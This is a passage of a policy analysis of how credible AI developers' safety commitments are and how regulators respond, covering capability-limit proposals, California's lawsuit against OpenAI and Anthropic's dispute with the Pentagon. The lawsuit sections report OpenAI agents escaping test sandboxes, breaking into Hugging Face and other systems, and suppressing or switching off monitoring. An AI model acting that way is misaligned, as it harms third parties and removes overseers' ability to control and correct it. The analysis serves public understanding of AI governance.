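In September OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would require developers to accept embedded evaluators (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators also need supporting measures, such as requiring companies to fix the problems the evaluators find. In the worked example, even inspectors who caught every breach would deter nobody if a breach led to no penalty and no lost business.

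### Shared limits on capability

On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards and human capabilities improved. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) describes a second principle, that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold. For the first threshold, OpenAI wanted the criteria to focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing.

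OpenAI suggested using perplexity as a measure, alongside other evaluations. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. If it always gave the correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of both mean better prediction.

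Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that it called on other developers to make the same commitment. The proposal committed OpenAI to very little, because it had no numerical threshold, timetable or enforcement body. The pledge would bind the company only if somebody could establish that a particular model surrendered control.

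OpenAI gave up more by publishing the measurements. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, had released the company's perplexity figures on November 22. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki as acknowledging that they gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. OpenAI cannot recover what it gave up, because its rivals have already seen the figures. However, outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out.

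On December 4, Anthropic responded by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed work on shared measures but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit, mainly because it does not capture reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's scores for four OpenAI models on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests.

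| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher.

Kaplan also objected that developers could evade the limit while giving up almost nothing, by training a model in a way that worsens its loss but not its abilities, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track models' capabilities after all training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic already publishes some figures on AI's share of its research in *Measurements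 for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of evasion. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to some ordinary text, but it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones.

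They still support the limit, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, and note that Pachocki did not name one. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit would stop them from using. A company that later broke the limit could catch up quickly, so this commitment would be easy to reverse, and the gain from reversing it would grow over time.

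Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, SB 53's threshold for a frontier model. If Kaplan counted everything the law counts, most of those models fall outside the law. Neither of the changes OpenAI requested in August would alter that threshold.

### Silence, late reports and convenient clarifications

Developers also send signals without meaning to. Suppose three developers run the same safety test and get good, middling and bad results. The one with the good result publishes it. Readers then suspect that the other two did worse, so the developer with the middling result gains by publishing too, and only the one with the bad result stays silent.

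This reasoning fails if publication would do harm, as publishing details of how model weights are secured might, or if readers don't know that a developer ran the test. Google's silence about whether Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to excuse, because a yes or no would not have helped an attacker.

A late report, such as Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, is better than none, but the delay lets the developer avoid scrutiny while people are deciding whether to trust the model. Sincere developers can also miss deadlines, particularly when a model is changing quickly. A developer that announces the delay, explains it and sets a new date gives outsiders a commitment they can check. xAI, for example, missed the first deadline for its safety framework, set a new one and then missed that too.

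Reporting an incident that no rule requires a developer to report can be evidence that it still means to comply, because the report could harm the developer. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack may be weaker evidence, since the victim was another company that could have made the attack public, and OpenAI may not have been able to keep it quiet.

A developer gives particularly weak evidence that it still means to comply when it clarifies a rule in the same document that relies on it. OpenAI did this with its rule on misalignment safeguards in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. A developer looking for an excuse would write the same explanation as one that had always read the rule this way.

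The clarification would have been stronger evidence that OpenAI still meant to comply if the company had published it before knowing how the model would score, because it would have risked committing itself to a reading that later proved inconvenient. OpenAI's admission in the same system card about the limits of its monitoring is more credible than the clarification because it went against the company's interest.

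### Expired and unratified arms treaties

Governments have also promised to observe limits that did not legally bind them. The United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it. Both governments said they would respect its limits as long as the other did. In 1985 President Reagan decided to dismantle a missile submarine so that a new one could enter service without exceeding one of the limits. The United States abandoned the policy the following year.

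New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump called for a new treaty instead, but days after New START expired, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

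Outsiders could check these declarations because the limits applied to large objects, and both sides had agreed how to count them. Satellites could photograph missile silos, submarines and bombers, and SALT II banned deliberate concealment that would hinder verification. Even so, the United States accused the Soviet Union of violations. New START also limited warheads, which satellites cannot count when they are inside a missile. Inspections had stopped in 2020, so by 2026 Russia's promise was easier to check for missiles and bombers than for warheads.

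Promises that depend on a rival's restraint, like those in Anthropic's current policy, work best when each side can see what the other is doing. Satellite photographs of a data center, however, don't show which model is training there or what it can do. AI developers also haven't agreed on a unit to count, as the dispute over perplexity shows. Rivals have less time to respond than they would to a missile buildup, which usually takes months or years, because a developer can give millions of people access to a finished model in a day.

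The same problem would affect signals between governments. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that pausing AI research as soon as possible would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating. The signal would be more credible because a pause would be very expensive, but Chinese officials would also need a way to confirm that research inside the companies had stopped.

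## How regulators respond when a commitment is in doubt

A developer deciding whether to keep an expensive commitment must estimate how likely it is to be punished for a breach. Much of its evidence comes from how regulators reacted the last time a company's commitment was in doubt. A reaction that requires little of the regulator is weak evidence of what it will do next.

| Response | What it costs the regulator | What a developer can infer |
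|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Almost nothing, if the regulator never comments on investigations |
| Public warning | A little staff time, and some credibility if nothing follows | Officials have noticed the problem |
| New pledge | Some of the pressure for a law | Officials prefer self-regulation for now |
| Demand for documents | Staff time, and perhaps a court fight over the documents | Officials are gathering evidence that could support a case |
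| Lawsuit | Possibly years of legal work, and the risk of losing in public | Officials think they can prove that the company broke a law |
| Order to stop | The economic and political cost of halting the work | Continuing now carries its own penalty |

### Silence and public warnings

In February 2026, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The California attorney general's office later told Nolan that it could not comment on investigations, even to confirm or deny them.

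If a regulator never says whether it is investigating a developer, the developer learns nothing from its silence. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that it is under investigation. That estimate stays at 30% if the regulator never comments, but silence would lower it to about 18% if the regulator announced half of its investigations. Refusing to comment therefore preserves some deterrence and keeps investigations confidential.

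The drawback is that nobody learns what the rule means. Outsiders could not tell whether the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had rejected the allegation, was looking into it or had ignored it. OpenAI could keep using its own interpretation of the disputed clause.

The state's preparations could give a developer better evidence. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale* reports that his office was building an AI oversight program and had told OpenAI that it was still watching how the company kept its products safe. Speaking about a separate investigation of xAI, Bonta told Reuters that stopping a practice does not excuse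 a company for what it has already done. A developer that plans to fix a breach only if somebody notices it therefore cannot assume that the fix will end the matter.

Regulators can also begin investigations without announcing them. In June, a group of state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for documents on subjects including its internal policies. The Miami Herald carried the news, which came from an unnamed source.

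The states acted more openly after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face in July. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that 15 attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to Sam Altman in early August and directed OpenAI to keep all materials related to the attack. According to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), the coalition also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that led to the hacking until it could show that it was able to run them responsibly.

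The demand to stop came in a letter, which cannot compel a company to act. OpenAI had already shut down the research model and restricted its other frontier models, and it later resumed the paused work based on its own judgment of its new controls. The request to preserve documents had more practical force, because courts can penalize a company for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

Officials can also issue a warning before they have the facts right. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026), from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, describes OpenAI as having "released" the experimental model in July. The model had actually escaped from an internal test, and OpenAI had never planned to release it.

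### The White House accord

The federal government's main public response was to ask developers for new promises. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on August 4. The meeting produced a voluntary framework for reviewing models, but the government did not publish it, so outsiders cannot check whether companies are following it.

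The next agreement was public. On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
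2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the process, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and it carries no penalty. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not name a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The auditors report to the company's board, and the companies are to meet regularly and develop the standards themselves. None of the four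 controls requires a company to stop training or deploying a model.

The accord still has some advantages over earlier pledges. It covers training as well as deployment, which matters because the models that attacked Hugging Face were in a test inside the company. Its signatories include Meta, which has not signed the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI, which signed only one chapter. The 2023 White House commitments were to end once equivalent regulations came into force, but the new accord's signatories promised to carry out the controls "regardless of whether this is required of companies". A new law would therefore give them no reason to treat the promise as expired.

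Two of the promises are also fairly easy to check, since they require a company to have an outside evaluator and a board committee. Outsiders would find it much harder to judge whether the evaluator and committee are independent. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements with embedded evaluators in the seven weeks after the signing. Those arrangements could count toward the third control, but the companies may have planned them before the signing.

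The signing of the accord gave developers little reason to expect federal penalties soon. After a summer in which models had broken into other organizations' systems, the president asked the companies to supervise themselves and praised their "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks wrote that they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, told reporters that the accord was only "a start". His view is consistent with the text, in which the signatories acknowledge that it may one day make sense to turn the controls into law.

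### Demands for documents

The next day, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency had opened the investigation in the summer, before the accord. Observator News' *Investigaţie deschisă asupra OpenAI de procurorul general al Californiei*, citing Reuters, calls it the first formal US enforcement action to examine AI agents that act outside their set limits.

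The FTC's investigation covers the whole industry and is not an accusation, so an individual developer learns less from it than from a subpoena about its own conduct. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), sent in August, ordered OpenAI to appear before the state's attorney general as part of an investigation under Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened the state's formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in early September. In 2025, he had cleared OpenAI's restructuring after signing a binding agreement with the company, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. The agreement required OpenAI to make security commitments, including having an internal committee review the safety and security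 of each model. Unlike a voluntary framework, this agreement with the state's chief law enforcement officer cannot be rewritten by OpenAI alone.

TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that California Attorney General Bonta said in September that his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic and called the matter "a top priority". He then sent OpenAI a subpoena with further questions about cybersecurity incidents and risks. Bonta announced in a California Department of Justice press release, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), that he had served it the day before. Grande (2026), in *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*, dates the announcement to October 1, so he served the subpoena on September 30, the day the FTC confirmed its own investigation.

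A subpoena can change a developer's decisions because it covers records that no watchdog can see, but its value depends on how fully the company answers. OpenAI said in October that it looked forward to working with Bonta's office and would provide information about the attack and its response. By November, the state was complaining that OpenAI had sent only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes this passage of the state's complaint via CyberScoop.

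OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to do so. A company may also have good reasons to redact documents that describe security flaws. If the state thinks the redactions go too far, it can ask a judge to order fuller answers. A developer that never expects a regulator to go to court has less reason to fear a subpoena.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 47 days after serving the subpoena, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by any state over the cyberattacks.

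In its complaint against OpenAI, California makes two claims, one for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI broke this law by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and by letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without permission.

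According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Bonta alleges that OpenAI misleadingly assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI has acknowledged that it was not monitoring the tests that led to the attack. If the state can show that the company gave such an assurance about those tests, the admission will be strong evidence that the assurance was wrong.

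Bonta also used OpenAI's later disclosures against it. The Associated Press reports that he cited the company's discovery, announced in October, that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. He also cited OpenAI research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

The public nuisance claim does not depend on a promise. In California, a public nuisance is something that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this harm outweighs the social value of the tests. OpenAI could answer that the tests have considerable social value because they are meant to find dangerous abilities before a model's release. The state would probably reply that OpenAI could have run them in a secure environment.

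Courts have disagreed about how far nuisance law extends beyond its traditional subjects, such as pollution and blocked roads. In 2017, a California appeals court largely upheld a ruling that companies were liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes despite knowing the danger. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply that state's nuisance law to opioid marketing.

### More than 80 losses of control

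OpenAI had told the state about more than 80 occasions on which its agents escaped its control in tests, a figure the complaint cites. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found on their own.

The 80 incidents cited in Bonta's press statement are cases that OpenAI reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks, according to the International Business Times UK. The statement called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression that the others were similar. Some may have been serious. The complaint alleges, for example, that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. Others may have been minor, and without the underlying records, outsiders cannot tell how many were serious.

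The figure gives developers another reason not to search their logs too carefully, since a regulator may put the total in a press release. California can respond that not questioning OpenAI would have been worse, because the public would not have learned how often the company lost control of its agents. A regulator could reduce the incentive by treating a company that reports its failures in full more leniently than one that reports only a number.

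### Why California did not rely on SB 53

The state brought neither claim under SB 53, although Bonta is the only official who can sue for the law's penalties. A breach of SB 53 might still matter, because California courts let a plaintiff use violations of other laws to show that a business practice is "unlawful". But the two main allegations in news reports, misleading statements and unauthorized access, do not require the state to prove that OpenAI broke its safety framework.

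One likely reason is that SB 53 was written for much larger disasters. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the attack, because the reporting duty covers incidents that kill or injure people or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The second part of that explanation is debatable. SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it, but OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a software flaw does not amount to deceiving the company, or that the attack did not increase catastrophic risk. Ziosi and colleagues conclude more generally in their Carnegie Endowment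 report that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The Unfair Competition Law also offers the state more flexible remedies than SB 53, which punishes a developer's breaches with fines. Under the older law, a judge can order a company to change its conduct. SB 53 excuses false statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, but under the Unfair Competition Law the state generally has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public, whatever the company intended.

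The choice of law means developers can no longer assume that an incident outside SB 53 carries no legal risk. But they have learned little about how a court would treat a breach of a safety framework, because the lawsuit can be decided without answering that question. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex remains unsettled.

### What the state wants, and OpenAI's reply

California wants a court order requiring OpenAI to comply with the law and to test and develop its models safely. The company would have to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). The state also seeks civil penalties, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

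At $2,500 per violation, 80 incidents would cost the two named defendants only $400,000 in total, but courts can count violations differently. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson in an earlier case under the state's consumer laws, over the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, because the courts counted each misleading communication as a separate violation.

OpenAI mainly objects that the state has singled it out for a problem all the major developers share. The company says that since the attack it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one it commissioned, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta have also found their AI systems hacked into places they should not have.

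That reply has some merit as a complaint about fairness, and it is also relevant to what the state can prove. If every developer has the same problem, the failure may reflect the limits of current methods more than one company's disregard for safety. It answers the claim about misleading statements less well, because other companies' incidents do not make OpenAI's description of its own testing accurate.

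No court has ruled on the allegations. Bonta repeated them in his newsletter on November 22, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

The suit is a credible signal partly because California has a lot to lose by driving AI companies away. The Los Angeles Times cites a report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Budget projections suggest that this money helped turn a multibillion-dollar deficit into a surplus. Developers now have evidence that the state's attorney general will sue even one of the two companies most responsible for that revenue, at least after a widely publicized attack on a third party.

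### How a broken promise can become a deceptive practice

California's case uses a long-standing idea in consumer protection. A company that publicly makes a promise and does something else may have deceived the people who believed it, even if it was free to make no promise. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices.

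The FTC has often treated broken privacy policies as deceptive, and these policies resemble safety frameworks because companies write and can change them. Facebook, for example, settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises and accepted an order that governed its future conduct. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order. The amount was so large because the promise had become a legal obligation. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so a developer's first broken safety promise would be more likely to end in an order than a fine.

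States can go further under their own laws. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, five months before California did. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the case includes claims of deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office also wants to hold Altman personally liable. If a court accepts that claim, executives may take the public promises they approve more seriously.

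The same reasoning could give the White House accord some legal force. The signatories publicly committed to using outside evaluators. If one of them never hired any, while customers relied on its promise, a state or the FTC could argue that the company had misled them. Any penalty would come from laws against deception, since the accord has none of its own.

This route has serious limits, and they are easiest to see in the disputes over particular commitments:

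- **Vague promises are hard to prove false.** xAI's rule against deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test was specific enough to check. A promise of "robust" controls is not. Lawyers who notice the difference may advise developers to avoid numbers.
- **The promise must matter to the audience.** Customers may choose ChatGPT for its price or quality without knowing how OpenAI tests unreleased models. A business that buys an agent to work on its own systems is more likely to care.
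- **The people harmed may not be the people misled.** Hugging Face was the victim of a cyberattack whether or not it had read OpenAI's safety promises. This is one reason for California to add a nuisance claim.
- **A developer can withdraw a promise before breaking it.** Anthropic announced the end of its unilateral pause pledge before it had to choose whether to honor it for any model. A regulator would find it difficult to call the new policy deceptive when the company had explained the change openly.

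In 2004, the FTC brought a privacy case against Gateway Learning, which had collected customers' information under a promise not to share it, then rewrote its policy and applied the new terms to information it had already collected. The FTC treated this as unfair because the customers had already handed over their data. An AI developer's safety framework mostly governs future models, so it is harder to identify what people gave up in reliance on the old version. A customer that had signed a long contract because of a developer's pledge to pause would have a better argument than the general public.

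### Orders to stop

An order to stop is the strongest response because it takes the decision to continue away from the developer. OpenAI has no permit for its models that California could suspend, so the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has to persuade a judge to issue such an order.

Even if California wins its case completely, every product might stay on the market. News reports describe the state as seeking safer testing and development, not the withdrawal of GPT-6 Astra or ChatGPT. OpenAI has already introduced stricter test environments and more monitoring. A court order could make such measures compulsory, and OpenAI would then need the court's permission to drop them, but customers might notice no difference.

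The lawsuit came almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. By then, the company had released its next major model and voluntarily paused its most advanced training twice. A developer would learn from this that a state can impose serious legal consequences after an incident but is unlikely to act quickly enough to decide whether the next model is released.

### European powers and postponed deadlines

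Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model without first going to a national court. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, and it can impose fines. Its AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models. The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only in August 2026. Developers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts.

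The Act also lets the Commission turn a voluntary promise into a binding one. Before requiring any measures, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to adopt safeguards against a large-scale risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. The White House accord has no equivalent step.

The Commission expects different evidence from developers that have not signed the Code of Practice. In guidelines published in July 2025, it suggested that they compare their own measures with those in the Code. It warned that they may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about what they do. This applies to Meta, and to xAI for the parts of the Code that it did not sign.

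Refusing to sign is therefore not a breach, and a developer may sincerely believe that its own methods are better. But a developer that refuses loses some of the benefit of the doubt. The Commission promised that for the first year, until the enforcement powers began, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet put every measure in place as acting in good faith.

The AI Office can request information privately, so developers cannot judge its activity by its public announcements alone. Changes to the EU's own deadlines are easier to observe. The EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models, although models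 on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission sought the delay because technical standards and other guidance were not ready. This is a fair reason, since a company that must comply before it knows what compliance involves may spend a lot on the wrong measures. Critics could reply that companies had also lobbied for a delay, and that others will now expect lobbying to work again.

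A company has less reason to prepare for a new duty if it expects the EU to postpone it. Suppose a hypothetical company can prepare now for $10 million. If it waits and the deadline holds, hurried work and penalties will cost it $25 million, but if the EU postpones the duty, waiting costs nothing for the moment. The company would expect to save money by waiting if it thinks the chance of a postponement is above 60%.

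If one delay raises a company's estimate of the chance of another from 30% to 65%, the company will stop preparing. When many companies reason this way, they reach the deadline unprepared and can truthfully tell regulators that the industry is not ready, which makes another postponement more likely. Meanwhile, companies that prepared on time have paid for work that their rivals could put off.

A regulator can limit the damage from a delay by explaining what was missing, setting a new fixed date and publishing the missing standards well before that date. Developers can then tell a delay with a specific cause from a general reluctance to enforce the law. If the EU publishes the standards and still moves the December 2027 date, developers will have good reason to doubt the next deadline too.

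## When a government contests the developer's limits: Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to drop a safety commitment, whereas in most such disputes critics or officials press the developer to keep one. Anthropic refused, and the military kept using its Claude models for about seven months while the two sides disputed the terms.

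### The contract and the two limits

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other contractors' platforms. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. This history comes from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and most of it was undisputed.

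Anthropic's usage policy was looser for the military than for ordinary customers. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human making the decision.

In the fall of 2025, the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum directing that all the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, Lawfare reported.

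Anthropic gave a different reason for each limit. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to control weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could cause. That objection could disappear as models improve. On surveillance, it argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and this would remain true even if Claude worked perfectly.

### The February deadline

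On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened either to designate the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the Pentagon and its partners, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

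Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treats it as essential. The Pentagon's best answer is that both threats follow from the military's dependence on Anthropic, because a supplier's restrictions are a bigger problem when its product is hard to do without.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, the same week Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and that Anthropic would keep serving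 the Pentagon for up to six months.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It was the first applied to an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). A memorandum of March 5 gave the department 180 days, or until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products.

Talks had not quite ended. On March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close". Michael also wrote the four-page risk assessment behind the designation, in which he called Anthropic a "hostile party".

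### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had used two laws. Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington that he had made a separate designation under each.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
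| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | Any person may manipulate a product in a way that denies or disrupts its function |
| Early ruling | March 26: blocks the designation and the orders of February 27 | April 8: refuses to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | August 27: the designation is unlawful | September 25: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |
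| Cause of the designation | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |

Lin found that Hegseth had exceeded his legal authority, skipped required steps and acted arbitrarily. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of an operation. The company submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government instead argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, and said it had lost trust in the company. Lin also found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process.

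The D.C. Circuit had been more cautious about interfering from the start. It refused to suspend the other designation in April, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Its September ruling depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that this is manipulation whatever the motive. The definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the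 law in that case, unlike this one, requires an adversary. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that the law did not authorize the designation, according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

The majority's reading could apply to far more than Anthropic, because every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Safety frameworks count such training as a safeguard, so if deliberate refusals are enough, the government could treat an ordinary safeguard as a supply chain risk. Most developers are unlikely to face a designation, since a defense secretary would still have to decide that excluding the product was necessary. But that decision would depend more on the secretary's judgment than on anything unusual about the model.

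The two courts' conclusions about speech are harder to reconcile than their readings of the two laws, though both courts reasoned from the timing of events. Katsas noted that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and that the Pentagon had kept working with it until it refused the clause. Lin noted that the two limits had been in place for two years without trouble and that the punishment came the day after Amodei's public statement. Timing alone cannot show whether the Pentagon was punishing the refusal or the criticism, because Amodei's statement was both.

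Other evidence supports each judge in part. Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before the statement and tied it to the clause, which supports Katsas. But Michael listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press among his reasons for distrusting the company. And a dispute over one clause does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Hegseth may have excluded Claude from the Pentagon's own work because of the clause and imposed the wider boycott as a punishment.

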